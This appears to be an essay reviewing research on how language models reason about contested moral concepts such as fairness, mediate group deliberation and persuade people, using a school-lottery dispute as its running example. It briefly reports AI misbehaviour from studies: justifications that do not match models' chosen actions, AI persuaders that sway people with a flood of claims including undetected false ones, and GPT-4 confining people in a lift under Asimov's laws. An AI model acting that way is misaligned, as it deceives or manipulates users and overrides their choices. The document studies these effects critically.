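It is easier to check whether a conclusion follows when the premises are fixed. The neighbours may disagree about what justice requires and still agree about what it requires according to a particular philosopher. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały tested seven models, most of them among the leading ones of late 2024, on the theories of Rawls and Robert Nozick. Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. Nozick held that any distribution is just if it came about through just acquisitions and voluntary transfers.

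Asghari and Biały invented a world of conscious geometric shapes to keep the models from repeating an answer from a book. Shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses how many angles it has. They asked each model how to make this world just according to Rawls or Nozick. They graded the answers like student essays, on how well they recalled the theory, applied it and reflected on the result.

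QwQ-32B, an experimental model from the Chinese company Alibaba that wrote out its reasoning at length, was the only one to do well on all three. For Rawls, it compared the number of angles to natural talents, which people do not earn either. It first proposed compensating the shapes with many angles, then corrected itself. Rawls permits inequalities that help the worst off, so triangles might keep their advantage if a council of triangles made pentagons better off. For Nozick, it made the good observation that it was stuck because his theory is about holdings and transactions, while the question was about access to office. Its final answer was more mechanical, and made justice depend partly on whether the "initial acquisition of angle counts" was just, even though angles are not something the shapes acquire.

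Several other models did badly. Qwen2.5-7B credited Nozick with "justice as fairness", which is Rawls's name for his own theory. It also misread the scenario, and its answer aimed to help the shapes with few angles, which were already advantaged. Llama 3.3-70B recalled Nozick's theory but applied it wrongly, while Gemma 2 27B summarized the theory poorly but applied it correctly.

The experiment used one scenario, and the researchers who designed it also did the grading, so it is weak evidence of how models rank. It does show that at least one model could apply a conception of justice to a case it had presumably not seen before, and could identify where the conception did not fit. Chatbots could already help Ruth and Daniel in this way, for example by working out what Nozick's theory implies about a publicly owned school, though this would not establish whether Nozick was right.

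### Proposals for testing moral competence

A model might still produce a good answer for bad reasons. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Julia Haas and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. They think existing tests measure only performance, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a university newspaper that interviewed co-author Joshua May. May does not believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might.

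In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing a model's moral competence. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model has probably read the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them, and can imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. They recommend asking about strange cases that no textbook discusses, and asking each question in several forms. In one experiment they cite, models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was open-ended or multiple choice.

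The second obstacle is that moral judgements depend on many features, some relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie conceals a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Testers can change one feature at a time and check whether the answer changes if the feature is relevant and stays the same if it is not. The chatbot's answer about the school lottery should change if the council lets donors buy extra tickets, but not if it prints the tickets on green paper.

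The third obstacle is that standards vary between cultures and fields. Clever question design cannot remove this obstacle, and Haas and colleagues suggest a worldwide effort to write tests for particular cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives, so it may have no single standpoint to test. It also notes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current models lack it, whatever their test scores. That would count against treating a machine as a participant in the debate, but it matters less if the machine only contributes arguments.

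Real disputes about schools include many irrelevant details, and research on how models handle such details suggests that the worry about competence is justified. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues criticised most tests for pointing out the moral features of a case in advance, looking at verdicts rather than reasoning, and seldom checking whether a model notices that it needs more information. Language models compared well with people on the usual tidy cases, but several did worse than people when the important facts were mixed with unimportant ones. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgements by more than 30 per cent.

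Evidence also suggests that some models' stated reasons have little to do with their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the explanations of 13 models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Kohlberg thought that few adults reach the highest stages, at which people reason from general principles rather than from rules or rewards. The models almost always used the language of those highest stages, whatever the dilemma, and some models' justifications did not match the actions they chose. The study proposes testing models on dilemmas in which the noblest-sounding answer conflicts with the logically correct one, to see which one a model chooses.

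Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also complain, in *Beyond Verdicts*, that tests mostly check agreement with human judgements. *Position* (2026) reviews the tests and reaches a similar conclusion. It separates two questions, whether a model's outputs reflect people's broad values and whether the model can apply moral principles correctly to particular cases, and finds that researchers have mostly studied the first. Ruth and Daniel both value fairness and opportunity already, so the second question is the one that matters to them.

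### What a score measures

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that different tests reach different conclusions about the same models because everyone who designs a test has to decide what good moral reasoning is. LaCroix and Luccioni go further in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025), arguing that nobody can build a benchmark, or standard test, for whether an AI system is ethical.

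1. A benchmark compares a system's answers with the correct ones.
2. Ethical questions have correct answers of the kind a benchmark needs only if there are moral facts and we can know them. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any.
3. So designers must either take moral facts for granted or use something else in their place, such as what most people say.
4. What most people say does not establish what is right.
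5. So a benchmark cannot show that a system is ethical.

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable accident. If a car always chose as the players did, that would show only that it agreed with them. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that designers misuse moral dilemmas, because philosophers invented them to bring out conflicts between principles, not to have right answers. They add that even if there were moral facts, a test could not cover the rare and unforeseen situations in which a mistake does the most harm. They also worry that a company could advertise a high score as proof that its product is more ethical than a competitor's.

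The argument is convincing against anyone who treats agreement with the majority as a measure of ethics, but it goes too far. Philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist, but their dispute does not show that there are none, and a designer may reasonably rely on verdicts that nearly everybody shares. A system that advises a judge to accept a bribe has made a mistake, whichever theory of moral truth is right. The point about rare situations applies to every exam, including a driving test, which does not cover every road. It limits what a pass can prove but does not make the test worthless.

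Another reply does not depend on moral facts. Even if nobody can judge whether the chatbot's conclusion about the lottery is correct, people can assess whether its argument is valid, how much it covers and how well it responds to objections.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Every applicant has the same chance, so the lottery is fair" is not valid without the further premise that a procedure is fair if it gives everyone the same chance. Once the chatbot states this premise, Daniel can see exactly what he rejects. But validity is easy to achieve. "Whatever the council decides is fair, and the council has decided on a lottery, so the lottery is fair" is valid but would persuade nobody.

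Coverage means mentioning the considerations that bear on the question, and this is mostly what *MoReBench* measures. A coverage score measures how many points an answer shares with a list that one philosopher wrote and another approved. People who disagree about justice also disagree about what is relevant to it, so such lists are not neutral. Someone who cares only about desert may deny that parental income belongs on the list. Designers can reduce the problem by including whatever any of the main parties thinks relevant, and by publishing the list so that readers can object. The weights assigned to the considerations are harder to defend. An expert who gives desert +3 and opportunity +1 has already taken Daniel's side, and adding up the points hides this.

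Response to objections is the most informative of the three and the hardest to automate. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* mentions a 2026 proposal by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert to judge a policy by whether its justification survives critical scrutiny. For the lottery, a tester could put a good objection and a bad one to the chatbot with equal confidence and see whether it concedes only to the good one. The tester must still decide which objection is good, but this often requires less agreement than deciding whether the lottery is fair. Ruth can admit that Daniel's point about effort needs an answer, just as Gallie's rival supporters could see the force of a performance without changing sides.

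Opponents can therefore each mark some of the chatbot's arguments. Daniel can best judge whether it has argued for desert as strongly as he would, and Ruth can best judge whether it has done the same for opportunity. Each can then mark the chatbot's replies in defence of the other's side. If Ruth finds a reply to her objection that she cannot answer, she has learned something about the argument that she would not have learned from a total out of a hundred.

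## Letting a machine lead a discussion

Suppose the council asks Ruth, Daniel and three other residents to discuss the school lottery and produce a joint statement, with a machine leading the discussion. The machine can affect the result even though it doesn't argue for or against the lottery, because whoever leads a discussion frames the question, summarises what people say and steers them towards an outcome.

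### Framing, summarising and steering

"Is it fair to fill the places by lottery?" leaves Ruth and Daniel free to say what they think fairness requires. "How can we give every child the same chance?" assumes Ruth's view, so Daniel has to dispute the question before he can answer it. "Would a lottery improve exam results?" leaves out the word "fair", and the residents could discuss it for an hour without discovering that they disagree about what people deserve.

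A summary can change a person's view while seeming to report it. Suppose Daniel says that children should be able to earn a place. If the summary records that he "stressed opportunity", it attributes Ruth's value to him, and the others will reply to that. But a careful summary can also help people who misunderstand each other, for instance by showing that Ruth uses "chance" to mean a chance in a draw, while Daniel uses it to mean a chance to compete.

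How a leader steers a discussion depends on when the leader considers it finished, which could be after a consensus, a vote, or a list of remaining disagreements. Gallie hoped that rival uses of a concept would go on competing, and a leader who keeps pressing for consensus works against that. But the council has to fill the places by September and can't wait for five people to agree about desert. Human chairs also frame, summarise and steer discussions, many of them badly, but their habits differ. A single machine could bring the same habits of wording to thousands of discussions.

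### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system to lead discussions of roughly this kind. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher behind discourse ethics. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) compare it to a mediator who sees each party privately and then proposes something all of them might accept. A discussion of one question takes about 15 minutes and has these steps.

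1. Each participant spends five minutes writing an opinion of 10 to 200 words, which the others do not see.
2. A language model takes all the opinions as input and drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, much smaller model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several such winners.
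5. The participants rank these statements themselves, according to how far they agree with each, and the same voting rule selects the group's choice.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants say whether they prefer the first winning statement or the revised one.

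The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares the candidate statements in pairs. If one statement beats each of the others by a majority, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the rule compares how large they are. The researchers chose it partly because near-copies of a statement do not split its vote, which is useful because a language model may draft the same idea several times.

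Both models had extra training on data from earlier groups, the first on statements that participants had rated highly and the second on the rankings they had given.

### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part, usually in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

The researchers compared the machine with people by forming 75 groups of six and randomly making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. The machine did modestly better than amateurs,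 but this is little evidence of how it would compare with professional mediators, who would also talk to the parties.

Another 155 people, who had not taken part, judged the machine's statements to be clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The paper's summary also lists perceived fairness as an advantage. The judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, so this seems to refer to their impression that the machine's statements less often reflected the writer's own opinion.

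The researchers also measured whether groups ended up less divided. They took the percentage of members on one side of a question and subtracted the percentage on the other, so a group that split four to one scored 60. In three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, the score rose by about eight points on average. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. However, participants said that their own view had not moved in 60 per cent of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30 per cent.

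Another 372 people read and rated one another's written opinions without mediation, and their groups did not become less divided, so the machine's statements reduced division more than reading other people's opinions did. But people in the mediated groups didn't talk to each other either, so this comparison does not show whether the statements did more than a conversation would have. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, which suggests that the procedure may matter more than who writes the statement.

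To find out how the statements treated minorities, the researchers used a program that turns a text into a vector. They drew a line from the vector for "No, I disagree" to the vector for "Yes, I agree" and located each opinion and each group statement along it. On average, 29 per cent of a group's members were in the minority. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, exactly in proportion, and the revised ones gave them 0.36, so critiques helped the minority to affect the wording. People's own views moved somewhat the other way, as the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

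The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not change. Either good arguments or bias in the machine could explain this pattern. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved more towards a proposal when more of their group's statements favoured it, and found no significant relationship. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check only detects which side a statement favours. If the machine's statements usually framed prison in terms of cost rather than what offenders deserve, that could influence every group without the check detecting it.

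### Agreeing on a statement while disagreeing about a word

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that a narrow idea of democracy is built into the system's design. Working from the published descriptions, he makes four main complaints. The system adds up people's preferences but does not help people form them. Its makers controlled the agenda, because a language model generated the questions from examples they had written, and they then removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Participants write and rank alone and never answer one another. The procedure also treats agreement as something it must deliver, although Habermas wrote in 2022 that consensus is unattainable. On Palomo Hernández's reading, Habermas wanted people to argue while staying open to agreement, and accepted that they might not reach it.

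Some of these complaints are stronger than others. The complaint about the agenda applies mostly to the experiments, since, as he accepts, a group could bring its own question. It is still a fair warning, because one of the examples asked whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", which suggests that those taxes have already gone up. When he calls the system's approach to fairness utilitarian, he relies largely on a 2022 predecessor that added up predicted levels of agreement. The later version compares rankings, so it does not have to weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's.

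A more serious complaint is that participants never answer one another. If Daniel's critique changes the statement, Ruth sees the new wording but not his reason for it, and she can't ask him. She may accept a phrase she would have challenged if she had known what he meant by it.

The complaint about agreement is the most important one for a contested word, and an example shows why. Suppose the system offers the residents four statements about the lottery, which they rank from 1 (agree most) to 4 (agree least).

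| Statement | Ruth and an ally | Daniel and an ally | Fifth resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lottery is fair because every child has the same chance. | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Selection is fair because children earn their places. | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Every child deserves a fair chance of a place. | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| We disagree about whether a fair chance is a chance in a draw or a chance to earn a place. | 3 | 3 | 1 |

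The third statement wins, although it is nobody's favourite. It beats the first and second statements by three votes to two each, and the fourth by four to one. All five residents can sincerely endorse it, because Ruth takes "a fair chance" to mean a ticket in the draw and Daniel takes it to mean an open competition. Their agreement will end when an admissions officer has to apply the statement.

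The voting rule didn't cause this, because the fourth statement would have won if Ruth, Daniel and their allies had each ranked it second. But people who rank statements by how much they agree with them have some reason to prefer one that they can each read in their own way. Real statements from the Habermas Machine were much longer than these, and outside judges found them informative, so they may seldom be as empty as the winner here. Whether they are can't be determined from the published scores. People can give a statement a high endorsement rating while understanding it differently, and a statement could fall exactly halfway between "agree" and "disagree" even after losing one of the two senses of "fair".

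Agreement of this kind is sometimes enough. If all five residents want a lottery this year, the council can hold one without knowing whether they agree on what fairness means. But such agreement is inadequate if the statement is supposed to guide later decisions that depend on what the contested word means.

The designers offer an answer to Palomo Hernández in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), although they do not present it as a reply. They describe a "trilemma" from the political scientist James Fishkin, who thought that democracies struggle to combine equality, wide participation and careful deliberation. They also say that the common ground the machine looks for can consist of propositions that people accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing them. It can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y." People may also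 accept an outcome they disagree with as legitimate because the process was fair.

This shows that a machine of this type could do its job by reporting a disagreement, as the fourth statement in the table does. That statement might never win, though, because the system selects statements by how far people endorse them. Its designers also warn in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* that with large groups the same method might produce short, bland statements with little content. One remedy would be to ask people to rank the statements by how accurately they describe where the group stands, not by how far they agree with them. Daniel could then put the fourth statement first without conceding anything.

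A machine would be most useful in large groups, since no human mediator could combine a thousand opinions. The designers suggest dividing a thousand residents into a hundred tables of ten and finding common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among those groups. Anyone could inspect the statements at every level, and someone would need to, because a minority's sense of "fair" could be lost at each one.

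*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which also limits its size. It proposes AI representatives to deliberate for them. That would save Daniel time, but an argument made only to his representative gives him no reason to change his mind.

### A neutral leader with great powers of persuasion

A machine that leads a discussion may also be very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had 18,978 conversations. One of the researchers, Christopher Summerfield, had also worked on the Habermas Machine.

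In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned them a human persuader or one of several language models, and they were not told which. A control group chatted with a language model about something unrelated to politics.

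The debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations.

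| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The language models shifted people by about 13 points. No individual human persuader did better than the AI average, once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human persuader. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by about 7p per person, and the AI increased them by about 21p.

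The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote almost 300 words per message with hardly any delay, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

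These models had instructions to persuade, which a discussion leader would not have, so the experiments don't show that a machine told to be neutral would shift anyone by 13 points. But participants usually can't see the leader's instructions, and the company that supplies the machine can change them. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which ordinary conversations with chatbots shifted people's political views. A slight leaning could matter much more in a leader this persuasive than in a less persuasive human chair.

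When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is comforting if people have months to think, but not if the residents vote at the end of the afternoon, when the effect is near its height.

The experiments measured support for policies, not how people use a word, and facts alone will not settle whether the lottery is fair. But factual claims can still affect that question indirectly. If the leader makes thirty-seven claims about exam results, the residents will probably spend the afternoon on them, and Daniel's point about desert will look like a digression. The council could limit the length of the leader's messages and the number of claims in them. But even the slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, which is more than most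 people would want from a neutral chair.

### Leading by asking questions

A leader who only asks questions makes few claims, and so should lose much of this advantage. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a machine that largely works this way. Some earlier designs would have issued complete moral judgements, and others would have applied values that the user entered. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects to such designs because people's values change and people often cannot state them. The Socratic assistant starts from no particular ethical view. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* describes it as asking relevant questions, providing information and pointing out flaws in arguments, so that users learn to reason for themselves.

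Lara notes in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* that Socrates wanted to help people define a concept, usually a virtue, while the assistant is supposed to help them form moral beliefs that meet standards of evidence, clarity, logic and ethics. Ruth and Daniel disagree about what "fair" covers, so Socrates' aim is closer to what they need.

Questions can steer people too. In Plato's *Republic*, when Cephalus says that justice is telling the truth and paying what one owes, Socrates asks whether one should return weapons to a friend who has since gone mad. The question refutes Cephalus's definition with a counterexample, though Socrates offers no definition of his own. Suppose the machine keeps asking Daniel about children whose parents pay for tutors, and never asks Ruth about a child who worked for years for a place and lost it in a draw. It would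 then be arguing for the lottery, even if it made no claims. The residents could guard against this by reading all the questions afterwards and checking that the machine tested each conception of fairness against its hardest cases.

According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers want the assistant to check whether a user's judgement is ethically plausible as well as consistent and well informed, and this brings in substantive moral content. Suppose Daniel says that a child without a tutor deserves a place less. If the machine calls this implausible, it relies on a view of what people deserve, which is what he and Ruth are arguing about. If it checks only facts and logic, it will pass any consistent view, including some repugnant ones. For a discussion about a contested word, it seems better to leave the plausibility check to the other residents, who can object in their own names.

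People may not enjoy being questioned, either. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for a moral assistant and found that the Socratic one did well on the more rational tasks but lacked emotional attunement. It recommends a "Virtue Exemplar" by default and Socratic questioning when users ask to explore their values. The residents have in effect asked to do that, so the recommendation supports questioning them. But a parent whose child has just missed a place might feel cross-examined by a long series of questions.

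A machine can also combine questioning and mediation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests that an AI could coach people individually before the group meets, asking questions that help them state their views, but warns that the rapport this creates carries a risk of manipulation. The machine could privately ask each resident what would make a child's chance fair, then draft the group's statements from the answers. The candidates would then be more likely to include a statement that separates the two senses of "chance". If the residents could also read one another's answers, Daniel could reply directly to Ruth's reasons.

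## Checking whether rival meanings survive

The residents could all endorse "a fair chance" because the phrase allowed both meanings. A chatbot can fail in the opposite way, by presenting only one. Suppose an admissions officer asks a chatbot which of three schemes for filling the school's places is fairest, and it answers that the lottery is, because every child then has the same chance. The answer is clear and gives a reason, but it leaves out Daniel's view that a fair chance is a chance to earn a place, and the officer may never learn that anyone holds that view.

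### What ambiguity collapse is

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model reduces a term with several legitimate interpretations to just one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over its meaning. They use "ambiguity" broadly, to cover vague words such as "tall" as well as words with several meanings, such as "harmful". They think the stakes are especially high for contested concepts in Gallie's sense, such as justice and democracy.

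They accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful, but they are concerned about harm at three levels.

The first is the process of working out a meaning for oneself. When asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, a tutoring chatbot from the educational charity Khan Academy said, in Gatsby's voice, that the light stood for his yearning for the past and his hope of reuniting with Daisy. That is a reasonable reading, but a student who is given it no longer has to work one out.

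The second level is the output, which can hide alternatives and borderline cases. In 2023 a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT, instead of reviewing every book by hand, to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts". Whether the Bible depicts sex acts depends on how one reads the phrase, but a yes-or-no answer hides this. The output can also present a value judgement as a fact. A manager who asks a chatbot for the most "qualified" applicant may get a name without learning that the chatbot ranked productivity above teamwork.

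The third level is the wider ecosystem, where many small choices add up. When social scientists use a model to label posts as "toxic", their dataset reflects the meaning of the word that the model applied, and later researchers may treat those labels as correct.

People and institutions constantly settle meanings too, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating machines as a distinct problem. First, chatbots are cheap and always available, so people take a wide range of questions to the same system, and any habit it has of picking one meaning is repeated on a large scale. Second, people may be more likely to treat a chatbot's polished prose as the final word, and another person's answer as something to think about. Third, a chatbot usually picks a meaning without the safeguards that apply when a court or medical body does so, which follows a known procedure under its own name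 and leaves others able to appeal or publish a rival view.

The first reason seems right, though popular dictionaries have long had a milder version of the same effect. The second is a claim about how people behave, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues make it tentatively. The third is persuasive where a machine replaces a court, but less so where it replaces one person's private judgement, because a manager who decides alone what "qualified" means follows no procedure either.

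The word "legitimate" in their definition is also a problem. Daniel thinks Ruth's conception of fairness is mistaken, not a legitimate alternative to his own. If Dworkin was right that such questions can have a best answer, a model that chose one conception might have chosen correctly. The complaint is more convincing if it rests on uncertainty. The admissions officer should know that informed people disagree, and should see their reasons before acting, even if one side turns out to be right.

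### Counting what models say about democracy

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that models give only a few generic descriptions of value-laden terms such as "democracy", and that rarer but reasonable readings effectively disappear. They cite a study by Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), *What and Whose Knowledge?*, but its current version reports more mixed results.

They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, using 200 ordinary requests such as "write me an essay about" the topic. This produced 1.7 million responses. A language model broke the responses into 70 million separate claims, and a program then grouped the claims that imply one another. For each topic, the researchers calculated a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

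D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i, and D is the number of equally common claims that would produce the same diversity. If a model makes four different claims equally often, D is 4. If it makes one of them seven times in ten and each of the others once in ten, D is about 2.6.

Diversity rose with newer releases in most families of models. GPT-5 had the highest average diversity score, 2,621, but up to forty web pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, which is 18.7 per cent higher. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues tentatively attribute this to larger models' greater capacity for memorising. They also compared the models' claims about country-specific topics with Wikipedia. In five of eight countries, the claims matched the English pages significantly better than the local-language ones. In no country did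 they match the local-language pages significantly better.

These numbers are counts of claims, not conceptions. A model could make a thousand different claims about democracy that all treat it as a matter of holding elections, or describe two rival conceptions in two sentences. The five most common groups of claims about democracy that Wright and colleagues show are broad, and the fifth is about half as frequent as the first. This suggests that models repeat themselves, but not that any particular conception has vanished. The measure also doesn't account for whether claims are true, so a model can raise its score by making false ones. Few people read forty web pages, and someone who stops after the first may see fewer conceptions of democracy than a chatbot would have given her.

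### Different notions of hate speech

Social media companies forbid hate speech and increasingly use language models to find it, so the definition a model applies can determine which posts stay up. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) collected 20 definitions from research, company policies, official documents and two chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. Every definition mentions a target and some kind of problematic content, but only some specify that hate speech can be implicit.

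Melis and colleagues then had three fairly small models sort posts from three labelled collections, sometimes with no definition of hate speech and sometimes with one built from these elements. In the first round, a model from the French company Mistral did best with either no definition or one that covered anything offensive. They infer that its built-in notion of hate speech is close to offensiveness in general. That inference is shaky, because a model that treated everything offensive as hate speech should flag too many posts, but this one usually erred by missing hate speech. Scores can also reflect a model's skill or its earlier exposure to the test posts. The researchers suspect such exposure in Meta's Llama 3.

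Some differences between models are plain errors. Llama 3 misjudged about 94 per cent of the sentences written to counter hate speech, such as those that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, even though no serious conception of hate speech includes them.

Results from a larger group of systems look more like a conceptual dispute. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave the same content to seven leading systems. Each test sentence combined the word "all" or "some", a group and a hateful phrase, and some added a call to exclude or harm the group, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work. The systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, interests or class, and they varied widely over Christians. People disagree about similar cases. Some think that contempt for any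 group can be hate speech, while others reserve the term for groups with a history of persecution. But the results would look much the same if the systems shared a definition and differed only in how certain they must be before they flag a post.

### Models judging by the same written principles

Developers put contested words into the principles they use to train models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle, which requires interpreting the principle.

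He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. They asked GPT-4 to run a lift under this and Asimov's other laws during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. It later released them because longer confinement might do more harm than good. The law does not specify how to weigh one kind of harm against another.

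He and colleagues reworded 56 principles from the 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution as rules for a single response. Five openly available models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. The models split in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85 per cent for two. One of those two requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

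The 85 per cent is weak evidence that reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues take it as a sign that they do. Such disagreement may well exist, but five judges who tossed coins would fail to be unanimous 94 per cent of the time, and one judge much stricter than the rest could produce 85 per cent alone. The conversations were also a random sample, so many presumably had little to do with the fate of humanity. Judges who agree completely about what would benefit humanity could still disagree about whether a chatbot's response "indicates" a desire for humanity's benefit when it corrects the grammar in a job application.

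A second experiment in the same study supports this explanation. He and colleagues had one model apply each of several rules under 12 methods of interpretation borrowed from law, such as reading a rule narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement on a scale from 0, when all 12 verdicts match, to 1, when they split evenly. Disagreement averaged 0.265 for a rule that a response "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. After a second model changed the wording to "must not promote or condone", the average fell to 0.027. A response about grammar neither opposes nor condones torture, so it could fail the first version of the rule but would pass the second. Most of the disagreement was therefore probably over responses that never mentioned the subject, and the new wording removed it without settling what counts as torture.

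### What result would count in a machine's favour

Models sometimes agree too readily. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a 2025 study led by one of them, Angelina Wang, which found that models told to give "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups. Suppose the council offers extra lessons to children who have just arrived without any English. On one conception of fairness, every child should get the same lessons, while on another, that would be unfair because it keeps the newcomers behind. If a model equates "unbiased" with the first conception, its answer favours one side while appearing neutral.

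Gur-Arieh et al. see a problem whether models disagree or agree. When the five judges differed, each had silently chosen one defensible reading. If they had all agreed, the problem would remain and might be worse, because people would take the agreement as proof that only one reading was correct. In contrast, He et al. treat disagreement mainly as a fault to reduce.

If both results count against machines, it is fair to ask what result could count in their favor. We would learn nothing about machines from an objection that no evidence could rebut. Evidence could rebut this one, because it is mainly about what a single answer contains rather than whether several models' answers match.

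| | Models give similar answers | Models give different answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Each answer gives one meaning** | The meaning looks settled and nobody sees an alternative | People talk past one another, though anyone who compares models can notice |
| **Each answer sets out several meanings** | The rivals survive, unless every model omits the same one | The rivals survive, and comparing models reveals more |

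Results in the bottom row would count in a machine's favour. Agreement on a single meaning would also count in its favour where people agree too, for example that a judge may not take bribes. A proper test would therefore compare models with people. If informed people divide evenly between two conceptions of fairness and models nearly always return one of them, the models have narrowed the debate. If people agree and the models differ, some of the models are probably wrong.

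The experiments on hate speech and written rules cannot show which row a model belongs in, because they required a verdict on each case and did not let a model reply that the verdict depends on the definition used. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of testing in *Computational hermeneutics*. They argue that several valid interpretations can coexist, and that tests should assess how well a system works with ambiguity instead of treating it as noise. They want developers to repeat and revise tests, involve people in them, and account for the setting where the system is used.

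Many of their examples come from art and literature, such as whether Andy Warhol's paintings of soup cans criticise or celebrate consumerism. A museum never has to settle that question, but the council has to choose a meaning of "fair", and parents will expect officials to apply the same one to every child. He and colleagues are right that inconsistency harms people. But officials can apply one conception consistently and still tell parents that they chose it and what the main alternative was.

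### What developers tell their models

Asking the public to write the principles does not remove the problem. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants submitted over 1,100 statements, including a call for AI to accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and a call for developers not to train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. According to He and colleagues, the developers filtered out many such conflicts, but several remained.

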